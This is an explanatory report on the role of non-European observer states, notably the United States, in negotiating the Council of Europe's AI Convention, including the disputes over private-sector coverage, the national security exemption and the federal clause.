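# Observer states from outside Europe in the negotiation of the Council of Europe AI Convention

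## Who the observer states were and how they took part

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a binding treaty that commits the states that join it to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states based in Strasbourg, adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The organisation is separate from the European Union, though every EU country is a member.

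Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate the treaty: the United States, Canada, five Latin American countries (Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. They sat in the negotiating committee as observers, so they could speak but not vote.

### From CAHAI to the CAI

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where each member state has a seat and a vote, makes the organisation's decisions. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a think-tank study that draws on interviews about the negotiation, traces the treaty to July 2019, when the ministers made AI a priority. That September they created the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a legal framework was feasible. The United States, Canada and Japan, which were among the later observer states, sat in CAHAI.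 One of the committee's two reports of December 2020 included case studies of national AI policy in Israel, Japan and Mexico. The other made the case for a new binding treaty over a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. CAHAI listed the possible elements of such a treaty in December 2021, and its mandate then ended.

Its successor was the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), led by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider. In June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to negotiate the treaty.

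| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4–6 April 2022 | The CAI holds its first meeting |
| 21–23 September 2022 | The CAI discusses the Chair's "zero draft" and sets up a drafting group |
| November 2022 | EU governments authorise the European Commission to negotiate |
| 11–13 January 2023 | The CAI confirms that only potential Parties may join the drafting group |
| 31 May–2 June 2023 | The first reading of the text ends |
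| 4 October 2023 | The Committee of Ministers admits Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay as observer states |
| 5–8 December 2023 | The second reading ends |
| 13 December 2023 | The Committee of Ministers admits Australia |
| 23–26 January 2024 | The third and final reading begins |
| 11–14 March 2024 | The CAI approves the draft |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the Convention |

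Between the last two steps, the draft went to the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. The Assembly backed it on 18 April by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. None of the eleven had a vote there either.

### Five standing observers and six newcomers

Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States have standing observer status at the Council of Europe, which lets them follow any of its expert committees. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay do not have this status and had to be admitted to the committee negotiating the convention.

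Israel was an observer by September 2022, when the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation that attended the talks, counted it among six observer states in its *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Five more states joined over a year later, after the committee had sought more observers. Schneider and the Secretariat, the Council of Europe staff who serve the committee, had met South American, African and Asian delegates at conferences in late 2022. Japan paid to translate and print a brochure on the organisation's AI work in Spanish, Portuguese and other languages, as the Secretariat noted in the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting* (2023). In September 2023, members of the CAI's Bureau, its steering group, were asked to encourage interested non-member states through their bilateral contacts, according to minutes from the Council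 of Europe (2023). Within a month, four Latin American states had joined as observers. The timing suggests that the recruiting worked, though the minutes do not connect it to any one country's application.

The Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the treaty, groups all eleven under "interested non-European States" (Council of Europe, 2024). That is wrong for the Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, whose territory is an enclave in Rome. When the Council of Europe announced the treaty's adoption, it used the phrase "non-member states", which is true of all eleven.

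The delegations differed considerably in size. The last column below shows the number of people named in the participant list for September 2022, an appendix to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022).

| State | Standing observer? | Seat in the CAI | Delegates, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | By September 2022 | 8 |
| Canada | Yes | By September 2022 | 7 |
| Japan | Yes | By September 2022 | 7 |
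| Israel | No | By September 2022 | 3 |
| Mexico | Yes | By September 2022 | 1 |
| Holy See | Yes | By September 2022 | 0 |
| Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay | No | From 4 October 2023 | – |
| Australia | No | From 13 December 2023 | – |

The American team included lawyers from the departments of State, Justice and Defense. Britain, a full member, sent four people.

### A voice without a vote

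Observer states could speak in the plenary, the full meeting of the committee, and submit comments and proposed wording in writing. They could also join the drafting group, the smaller closed meeting that worked on the text line by line. Only the 46 member states could vote, and only the heads of their delegations heard organisations applying for observer status.

Observer states had no vote, but they still had leverage because a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. A state that wants changes can threaten to stay out, which works only if the others want it in, and here they did. Hoxtell found that the European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide participation than about a demanding text. American negotiators insisted that they could sign only under the opt-in model, which would leave private companies outside the treaty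 unless a state chose to include them.

Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary, reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign. The summary wrongly counts the United Kingdom as an observer, and its printed date is earlier than the meeting it describes. Still, the position it attributes to the United States matches what Hoxtell's interviewees recalled. The same threat from Costa Rica or Peru would presumably have carried less weight, because a global AI treaty loses much more without the country where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

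### The closed drafting group

The dispute over who could sit in the drafting group became public in January 2023, but it began at the September 2022 plenary. According to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the United States proposed at that plenary limiting the group to potential Parties, meaning states (and the EU) that could later join the treaty. Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour. The rule admitted governments from other continents that had no vote, but excluded companies, academics and even the Conference of INGOs, a Council of Europe body that represents non-governmental organisations.

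ICC maintained that the minutes presented the proposal as approved when the committee had never formally approved it. The news outlet Euractiv reported the same in January 2023. In its *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the civil liberties group Statewatch quoted Euractiv's report that the exclusion was "based on a request of the US to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous sources added that the US had pressured the Secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature.

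The official account is blander and names no country. In the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the Secretariat wrote that "some Delegations" preferred a smaller drafting group and that the committee decided to create one after an exchange of views. Although that report is dated January 2023, the decision already appears in the list of decisions of 23 September 2022, the last day of the meeting, so it does not seem to have been added later. Council of Europe minutes also show that the Bureau treated the matter as settled when it planned the following sessions.

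The written record goes back to September, but it is harder to say whether those at the meeting had agreed. ICC had a representative there, so its denial deserves weight, although it was also one of the organisations that lost access. Schneider may have taken a lack of open objection for consent, and some of those present may not have realised that a decision had been made. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it is a guess. The claim of American pressure on the Secretariat comes only from Euractiv's unnamed sources.

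Six organisations then wrote to Schneider: AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked for places in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to watch. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), four member states supported closer observation. ICC named Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations. Schneider replied that the committee had already decided, and invited the voting members to consider whether to revise the decision. They left it unchanged. ICC also reported, though the Secretariat did not, that the UK and the EU recommended keeping the group closed and the other countries then went along with them. The proposal may have been American, but European governments had the votes to overturn it in January.

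Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticised the exclusion of civil society from the drafting in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), and blamed it on "non-Member States". They thought the committee had copied the wrong precedent, the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which dealt with police cooperation. Civil society had taken part when the Council of Europe modernised its data protection treaty. Seven groups followed on 28 January with the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), which asked for a treaty that covered private companies and national security. Governments later made the largest exceptions on those two subjects, and the groups could not argue for their position in the drafting meetings.

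Schneider answered that openness does not require every meeting to be open. He said outsiders had contributed heavily to CAHAI's work, and that they would now receive each new draft with reasons for the changes and could comment in the plenary. In February he added that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public, according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023). Officials told Hoxtell that talks among states alone were faster and more candid, and that leaks had been complicating the negotiation.

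The argument about candour is plausible and common in diplomacy. The leaks explain the later tightening of the rules better than the original decision to close the drafting, because Schneider complained of "recent" breaches four months after the September meeting. As for speed, the committee missed its first deadline of 15 November 2023 by four months, but the EU's late start makes it impossible to tell whether open drafting would have taken longer.

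In practice the consultation had limits. The Secretariat raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential" in February 2023, and Hoxtell found that this kept organisations from consulting their own members. The organisations also had little time to comment. The committee made one adjustment late in the year, scheduling the December drafting session before the plenary so that everyone could discuss the new text. Officials credited civil society with some of the final language, mostly in the Explanatory Report. When the CAI approved the draft in March 2024, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions protested against both the draft's contents and the way the committee had examined it, as the Secretariat noted in the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024).

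### Seven states with little on record

Confidentiality also hides what most of the observer states did. The Secretariat wrote up nine plenary meetings between September 2022 and March 2024. It sometimes attributed a view on the treaty text to the EU, such as its wish to restore a clause on settling disputes, but never to any of the eleven. Public knowledge of the American, Canadian and Japanese positions comes from the press and interviews. A delegation may therefore have spoken about the text even if the official reports attribute no view to it.

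**Mexico** took part from early on. It sent one delegate, the deputy to its permanent observer in Strasbourg, to the September 2022 meeting, and ICC noted its presence again in January 2023. The plenary reports contain no Mexican proposal. At the September meeting, some delegations, "particularly from non-European States", asked the committee to settle the overall direction before going through the draft in detail, and to treat the treaty as a potentially global instrument that should include their perspective. Mexico may have been one of them, since the only observer states present were Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, but the Secretariat did not name the speakers.

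The **Holy See** sent nobody to the September 2022 meeting. Four member states (Croatia, Cyprus, Iceland and Monaco) were also absent. The plenary reports attribute no statement on the text to the Holy See.

Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay missed the first reading. Schneider welcomed them on 24 October 2023, at a meeting on the scope of the treaty, the definition of AI and the basic principles. He mentioned that delegations could now speak online in the plenary, which must have helped governments so far from Strasbourg. The Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) and the later reports attribute no comments or amendments to any of the four. Statewatch published written comments on the zero draft, but those date from September 2022, a year before the four had seats.

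**Australia** had the least time to take part. In December 2023, while its application was pending, it could only listen online, according to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023). It attended its first meeting as an observer state in January 2024. Schneider opened that meeting by asking delegations not to make new proposals or reopen agreed passages, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024). Australia could still take sides on the unresolved parts, especially those on private companies and national security. The plenary reports do not record whether it did.

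## Whether the treaty binds private companies

The Convention places its duties on governments, not directly on companies. Negotiators disagreed about whether governments would have to apply its rules to private companies as well as to their own ministries, police forces and courts. Under the US opt-in model, each state would decide. The European Commission wanted the rules to apply to companies unless a state exempted them.

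### The US proposal of June 2023

In both the zero draft of June 2022 and the revised version of early 2023, the article on scope covered AI activities by "public or private actors", according to Stoyanova's legal study of the published drafts, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Statewatch described the zero draft as having rules only for AI in the public sector, but Stoyanova's account is safer to rely on because it quotes the article itself.

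The United States presented its opt-in model at the plenary that ended on 2 June 2023. Euractiv reporter Luca Bertuzzi published the wording days later in *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023). By default, the treaty would cover only AI that a state, or someone acting for it, designed, developed or used. When signing or joining the treaty, or at any time afterwards, a Party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" to other AI. A state that made no declaration would have no duties concerning companies, apart from its own contractors.

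Bertuzzi noted that states joining a treaty usually announce which parts they will not follow. Under the American model, a government could leave its companies out without announcing anything, which would spare it some embarrassment. Bertuzzi also reported that the Secretariat had tolerated the idea for the sake of wide participation. One anonymous source suggested a further motive, that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it did for the Cybercrime Convention, but nobody has confirmed this on the record.

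Another argument concerned the committee's mandate, which called for a binding instrument "of a transversal character". In CEPA's *Europe's Push to Regulate AI Accelerates*, Bertuzzi took this to mean an instrument for both public and private organisations. His reading is reasonable, since "transversal" means cutting across sectors, but the passage of the mandate quoted in the Explanatory Report does not mention companies.

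The next draft, which came out in July 2023, dropped the words about private actors. It also dropped the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", through which, as Stoyanova explains, the earlier drafts had applied directly to companies. The Chair prepared this version with the Secretariat's help after the first reading, according to the introductory note in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023). The changes came weeks after the American proposal, which may have prompted them, though no public document connects the two.

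The new draft seems to have reassured companies. Hoxtell found that their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after its release. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and firms in the EU would have to comply with the EU's AI Act whatever the treaty contained.

### American reasons and American allies

The US negotiators faced a domestic difficulty because Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and had passed no general statute. The Biden administration could therefore act only within existing law, chiefly through executive orders. Its order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, but it also reached government contractors, because Congress had already given the executive authority over them. American officials told Hoxtell that they also did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policymaking.

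These reasons explain why the United States could not promise to regulate its AI companies. They do not fully explain why it needed the opt-in model, since the Commission's alternative would also have let it exempt those companies by making a declaration. The remaining difference was partly in how the exemption would look. Hoxtell concluded that the eventual compromise let the United States sign without the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

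Every account of the American coalition includes Canada and the United Kingdom. They differ on Israel and Japan:

- Bertuzzi named the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel in both articles from mid-2023.
- Hoxtell named Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. So did CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, a news summary from the last week of talks.
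- Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, listed all four, as Akin Gump had done.

Japan may have joined the others after June 2023, or Bertuzzi's sources may not have mentioned it. The later accounts that omit Israel do not report that it changed its position. All four therefore probably supported limiting the treaty to public bodies for at least part of the negotiation.

Only the British position is documented in much detail. The compilation of comments published by Statewatch includes "initial official-level views" from the United Kingdom, dating from the change of government in September 2022. Unlike several other delegations' comments, these did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector. No comparable document is public for the observer states, and nothing on record shows where the other seven observer states stood on private companies. In April 2025 the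 Secretariat told Stoyanova, in reply to her inquiry, that the preparatory documents, including states' positions, were not open to the public. This policy dates back at least to the 1960s, when the Committee of Ministers rejected a proposal to publish such papers.

### The case for including companies

The Commission favoured a treaty that would cover both public bodies and companies but let states opt out of the part about companies. Commission officials argued that AI can harm people's rights whoever uses it, and that a treaty only for the public sector would be too limited. They also wanted to establish the principle that companies have responsibilities, even if states could choose how to enforce them.

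Before the January 2024 talks, the Commission said that the American exemption would run counter to international law, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. The summary does not give the legal reasoning. One basis could be the European Convention on Human Rights, which already requires governments to protect people from some harms by private parties, as Stoyanova notes. That argument is good when applied to Council of Europe members but weaker for the United States, Canada and Japan, which are not bound by that convention.

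The Commission also had its own interest in the opt-out model, which matched the AI Act. The Act places obligations on both public and private organisations, so the model would have required little change from the EU. A weaker treaty would not loosen the Act's rules for companies in the EU, which is why, as Hoxtell explains, European negotiators could put wide participation first.

Civil society groups had no such fallback outside the EU. They argued that most of the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law come from how private companies design and use it. AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". In January 2024, hundreds of AI experts urged negotiators not "to abdicate our rights" in an open letter organised by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

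It is hard to establish whether *most* of the risk comes from the private sector, and the groups did not offer a count. The examples in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report include state activities, such as welfare benefits, policing, criminal justice and border control. They also include credit checks, recruitment, targeted advertising and the selection of online content, which are mostly done by companies. A treaty confined to public bodies would miss nearly all of this second group.

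### Three options in December 2023

The draft of 18 December 2023, which the Council of Europe (2023) published after the second reading, left open whether the treaty would bind private companies. It contained three versions of Article 3.

| Version | Public bodies and those acting for them | Other private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | The treaty applies | The treaty applies on the same terms |
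| Option B | The treaty applies | Each Party "undertakes to take appropriate steps" to put the treaty into effect |
| Option C | The treaty applies, and each Party must take all appropriate measures, including legislation | The treaty applies, but each Party undertakes only to take steps to address risks "progressively" |

The draft does not attribute the options to any delegation. Option A was the closest to what the Commission and civil society wanted. Option B would have suited the United States better, since it limited the full set of obligations to the public sector. Option C looks like an attempt at compromise, since it included companies in the treaty but gave governments an indefinite period to deal with them.

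None of the three options was the opt-in model of June. Even under Option B, a Party would have had to do something about private companies. Yet Digital Watch's summary of the Commission's position before the January talks still described an American proposal for an automatic exemption. The public record does not show why. The United States may have been pressing its original text alongside the published options, or the Commission may have regarded Option B as too close to an exemption to distinguish the two.

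The January 2024 reading, planned as the last, ended without agreement. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* blamed neither side alone, and criticised the Commission for seeking its own broad exemptions, including on national security. When the committee reconvened in March, the dispute over companies was still so serious that CADE described the treaty as close to collapse. The committee approved a text that week.

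The compromise combined parts of the December draft. Its treatment of public bodies closely follows Option B, and the duty to "address" private-sector "risks and impacts" comes almost word for word from Option C. Negotiators made that duty firmer by removing "progressively" and replacing "undertakes to take steps" with "shall". But they also loosened it. Option C would have had states act "in accordance with the requirements of this Convention", while the final text requires only conformity with the Convention's "object and purpose".

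### What Article 3(1)(b) requires

Article 3(1)(a) of the final treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each Party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf", such as a company that runs a benefits system under a government contract. Article 3(1)(b), which has four parts, concerns all other private actors, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

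Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI activities in line with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 1, that purpose is to keep such activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Explanatory Report, a government must adopt measures or keep suitable ones in place to meet this duty, and acknowledging the risks is not enough.

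A Party can meet the duty either by applying Chapters II to VI to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures". Those chapters hold nearly all the substance of the treaty, including its principles on transparency, equality and privacy. They also require that people be able to complain to an authority when AI violates their rights, and that governments have arrangements for assessing risks and, where appropriate, for testing systems before first use. A Party that prefers other measures does not have to extend these requirements to companies. The Explanatory Report adds that such a Party need not pass legislation and may rely on voluntary measures.

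Each Party must submit a declaration, either when it signs or when it ratifies or accedes, stating how it intends to meet the duty. It can amend the declaration at any time. The wording does not prevent a government from first applying Chapters II to VI to companies and later switching to other measures, although the drafters evidently hoped for the opposite change. The Explanatory Report says they expected the approaches of the more cautious Parties "to develop over time", which is roughly what "progressively" had meant in Option C.

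In carrying out the duty, a Party may not derogate from its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This safeguard protects commitments a state has already made, but creates no new ones for a state that has made few.

Stoyanova doubts that the two ways of meeting the duty differ as much as they seem to. Governments have wide discretion under both, and many obligations in Chapters II to VI already allow them to "adopt or maintain" whatever measures they think suitable. The doubt is justified for the broad principles but less convincing for the rules on complaints and risk assessment. If a government applies those rules to companies, a critic can point to a specific thing it has failed to provide, whereas a critic of "other appropriate measures" can only argue that they fall short of the treaty's general purpose.

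Article 24 makes it harder for a state to choose other measures and then do nothing. Each state must report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the states that have joined, within two years of becoming a Party and periodically after that. The report must detail what the state has done under both Article 3(1)(a) and Article 3(1)(b), so it has to cover companies whichever choice the state made. The Conference can discuss the effects of a declaration and make recommendations, but the treaty gives it no power to punish a Party whose measures are weak.

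### Did the opt-in model prevail?

Hoxtell concluded in November 2025 that it did, and took this as a sign of significant American influence. Comparing the two proposals with the final text supports only part of that judgement.

| | US opt-in model | Commission's opt-out model | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Party makes no declaration | It has no duty concerning companies | It must apply the treaty to companies | It must still address risks from companies, and it has failed in its duty to declare |
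| What a declaration does | Extends the treaty to companies | Exempts companies | States whether the Party will apply Chapters II to VI or take other measures |

Hoxtell is right that the treaty's detailed rules apply to companies only where a Party chooses to extend them. But a Party cannot ignore private companies altogether, as the opt-in model would have allowed. Hoxtell comes close to this view later in the same study, crediting the Commission with preventing a complete exclusion of the private sector. Another passage goes too far in describing the treaty as excluding private-sector applications.

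The most important practical gain for the United States and its allies was that they can join the treaty without passing a law on private AI, and can count companies' voluntary commitments as compliance. They also avoided a formal exemption, because the text presents "other appropriate measures" as a legitimate way to meet an obligation. Lamont wrote that states could "pick and choose" whether to apply the treaty's provisions to companies, and questioned whether the US Senate would approve it even with that flexibility.

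The Commission secured a duty that applies to every Party, and Hoxtell credits it with the requirement that governments explain their approach in a declaration. This declaration was optional in the American proposal but compulsory in the final text. Hoxtell also credits the EU's resistance with bringing government contractors into the treaty. That is doubtful, because the American proposal of June 2023 already included them, and Hoxtell's own account of the US position describes their inclusion as acceptable to Washington from the start.

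Civil society did not get the equal treatment of public and private actors it had asked for. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which had earlier called for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders", did not get it either. When PACE backed the draft in April 2024, it regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

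### The first three declarations

The Dutch government's Treaty Database records signatures and declarations on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The entries up to the end of June 2026 include three declarations about private companies.

Norway made the first declaration about private companies on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. In one sentence, it undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, but it did not name the laws it would use to do so.

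Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed on 15 May 2025. Its declaration repeats the language of Article 3(1)(b) and does not identify any measures. The treaty requires a Party to specify "how it intends to implement this obligation", which could mean describing its plans, but Ukraine evidently thought it was enough to name one of the two choices. If other governments do the same, outsiders will learn very little from the declarations and will have to wait for the reports under Article 24.

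When the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU. This declaration is the most informative of the three, because anyone can compare the Act with the treaty. It also ties the treaty's effect on companies to the Act's timetable. On 7 May, negotiators had agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply that August. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that, under the deal, the rules for areas such as employment and education will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products from August 2028.

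None of the eleven observer states had made a declaration by then. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay had signed, and the Treaty Database's log of changes confirms that Uruguay did so without one. The United Kingdom, also a signatory, had not made a declaration either. The rules allow all six to wait until ratification. The governments that reportedly fought to keep companies out of the treaty had therefore not yet declared what they would do about private companies.

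## National security, federal states and other negotiated terms

The United States wanted the treaty to have narrower coverage of private companies than the European Commission did, but it reportedly wanted broader coverage of national security, which it did not get. Negotiators also made several less conspicuous changes that helped states outside Europe to join, although the public record rarely shows which delegation asked for them.

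The table compares three versions of the text: the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) from January, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) from December, and the Council of Europe's final treaty (2024). "Inferred" means a change suits some observer states but no source attributes it to them.

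| Term | January 2023 | December 2023 | Final text | Link to an observer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | No exemption | Four versions of an exemption | Parties need not apply the treaty | Reported: the US opposed an exemption |
| National defence | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty (proposal) | Outside the treaty | Japan questioned the wording in 2022; no known effect |
| Federal states | No clause | "To be drafted" | Article 33 | Inferred |
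| Reservations | None allowed | None allowed (not yet agreed) | Only the federal one | Inferred |
| Human rights | Each Party's own obligations, plus a common test for public bodies | Each Party's own obligations | Each Party's own obligations | Inferred |
| Means of compliance | "Necessary measures in its domestic legislation" | "Adopt or maintain" measures | "Adopt or maintain" measures | Inferred |
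| 1981 data protection convention | An example | Three versions | An example, "as applicable" | Inferred |
| Definition of AI | The committee's own | The OECD's | The OECD's | Inferred, but it suited the EU too |

### The American case for covering national security

American officials argued that the treaty should cover AI used for national security. According to Hoxtell, they expected the treaty to be open to any government. If it covered national security, a country that abuses human rights, such as China, would have to accept limits on its security services or stay out. With an exemption, it could join without accepting those limits. The officials also thought that if the treaty was to become a global standard, states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

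The argument about China is the weaker of the two, because an outside state can join only if the existing Parties agree unanimously, so they could turn China away whatever the treaty covered. The argument about setting a standard does not depend on which states apply to join.

The European Commission could not agree to bring national security into the Convention because EU governments had given it no mandate to do so. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had excluded military uses without explicitly exempting national security, but EU governments insisted that all security, intelligence and defence uses stay outside the Act, and they prevailed. The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position.

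Hoxtell's account of the American position rests on two interviews, and the point about China on only one. The published drafts are consistent with the account. The January 2023 draft excluded only national defence. In July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) excluded neither defence nor security from its scope, though it let governments keep the security exceptions already in their own law and treaties. A general exemption for national security first appeared in the December draft, when EU governments had been arguing over the same question in the AI Act for many months.

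### From four options to Article 3(2)

The December draft offered four versions of the exemption:

- **Option A** freed a Party from applying the treaty to AI that protected "essential national security interests", including through foreign intelligence, if the activities respected international law, human rights and democratic institutions.
- **Option A2** was nearly identical but did not mention democratic institutions.
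- **Option B** preserved a Party's ability to take the security measures "that it determines are necessary", consistent with its international obligations.
- **Option C** let a Party restrict the treaty's provisions where this kind of AI activity was necessary to protect essential security interests and complied with international law.

The draft does not identify who proposed each option. Option C was closest to the American position as Hoxtell describes it, since under that option the treaty would have applied to security agencies until a government restricted it. Option B would have given governments the most freedom, because each would have judged for itself what was necessary.

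Article 3(2) of the final treaty follows Option A but is looser. Negotiators removed the word "essential" and extended the exemption to activities "related to" protecting national security. They also replaced "if" with "with the understanding that" before the reference to international law, human rights and democratic institutions. Under Option A, an intelligence agency that violated human rights would arguably have lost the exemption and become subject to the treaty. The final wording makes that harder to argue. The violation would still breach the state's other human rights obligations, but probably not this treaty.

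Civil society groups had opposed any such exemption. In July 2023 some of them wrote to the committee's Chair asking for a treaty "without blanket exemptions" for defence or national security. The letter is reproduced in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). AlgorithmWatch later warned that the exemption could become a cover for uses of AI that violate people's rights. Hoxtell counts the human rights wording in Article 3(2) as a victory for these groups, but it was a modest one, because all four options in the December draft already referred to human rights law and three made compliance a condition of the exemption. The groups may have helped to get that language into the draft, but governments weakened it afterwards.

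The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report interprets the exemption fairly narrowly. It notes that many human rights treaties already apply to national security, so security measures that interfere with people's rights must have a basis in law and, where those treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. The Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It could therefore apply to a facial recognition system when police use it to find a burglar, but not when counter-intelligence officers use it to follow a foreign agent. However, the treaty does not define national security, so governments have considerable room to decide which of their activities qualify.

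The preamble comes closer to the American concern about repressive governments. It opposes the use of AI "for repressive purposes", including unlawful surveillance and censorship, but a preamble does not create duties. One version in the December draft went further, condemning "documented and ongoing use" of this kind by "some States". No source names the delegation behind either wording.

### National defence and Japan's comments

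Article 3(4) deals with defence separately: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A government may choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services, but military AI is outside the treaty. Article 3(4) also lacks the human rights wording of Article 3(2), although the Explanatory Report notes that international law still covers military uses. The drafters copied the sentence almost exactly from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. This is enough to explain the exclusion, even if no observer state pressed for it.

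Japan had questioned the boundary between defence and security early on. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Statewatch published, includes a short entry from Japan and none from any other observer state. Japan asked how "national defense" differed from "national security", which it considered broader. It also doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian AI at the design stage, when the same system might serve both purposes. The final treaty treats defence and security separately, and the Explanatory Report discusses such "dual use" systems. Both fit Japan's questions, but no source links either to Japan's entry.

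Japan called the draft's scope "unclear and too broad", without mentioning companies, and listed provisions it thought too ambitious. These included two bans in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022). One would have stopped public authorities from using AI with biometric data to identify people or infer their emotions. The other covered certain kinds of social scoring, in which a person's behaviour determines access to essential services. Both bans were gone by January 2023. Japan may have contributed to their removal, but two member states also had doubts. Sweden asked why the draft singled out these practices, and Malta argued that rules on activities such as social scoring did not belong in an instrument about technology.

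### The federal clause

A reservation is a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes or limits one of its obligations. The January 2023 draft prohibited reservations and contained nothing on federal states. A footnote in the July draft left open whether to allow reservations. The December text, which the Council of Europe (2023) released with its final clauses, repeated that footnote and added an empty Article 33 entitled "Federal clause (to be drafted)". Negotiators therefore wrote the clause in the last three months of the talks.

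Under the final Article 33, a federal state may limit its obligations to fit the constitutional division of power between its central government and its states or provinces, but the treaty must still apply to the central government. A state can make this reservation when it signs, ratifies or accedes, and Article 34 allows no other.

Suppose the United States ratified the treaty with this reservation. A federal immigration agency that used AI to screen applications would have to follow the treaty in full. A state welfare agency with a similar system would also be a "public authority", a term the Explanatory Report applies to every level of government, so the United States would be responsible for both agencies if it had not made the reservation. Under the reservation, where the Constitution leaves the matter to the states, the federal government would only have to send the relevant provisions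 to the state's authorities with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act, and a state could decline without putting the country in breach.

The same would hold in Canada if a provincial health ministry used AI to rank patients for surgery. The federal government could recommend that the province explain the rankings and let patients challenge them, but the treaty would not oblige it to impose those safeguards where the constitution gave it no power to do so.

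According to the Explanatory Report, the reservation lets a federal government leave gaps in coverage only where they follow from the country's constitution or similar fundamental principles. If Congress had the power to regulate a particular use of AI by the states, the reservation would presumably not apply to that use. The gap could still be large, because American states and their local governments run most of the country's police forces, courts and schools.

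No source records who asked for the clause. The Explanatory Report presents it as a way to let as many states as possible join, and cites the Cybercrime Convention and the 1951 Refugee Convention as precedents. Five of the eleven observer states are federations (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States), so it is reasonable to infer that some of them wanted it. European federations could also benefit from the reservation, including Switzerland, which signed the treaty for itself, and Austria, Belgium and Germany if they joined in their own right.

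### Human rights outside the European system

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member of the Council of Europe but none of the eleven observer states. If the AI treaty had used that convention as its standard, observer states that joined would have indirectly accepted European human rights law.

Article 4 avoids this problem by tying each Party to its own commitments. A Party must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with its human rights obligations under "applicable international law" and its domestic law. The Explanatory Report lists treaties that the negotiating states may have joined: eight from the United Nations, ten from the Council of Europe and the EU, and seven from the Americas, beginning with the American Convention on Human Rights. Mexico and Peru would therefore be held to their inter-American obligations, while Japan would be held mainly to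 its obligations under the UN treaties.

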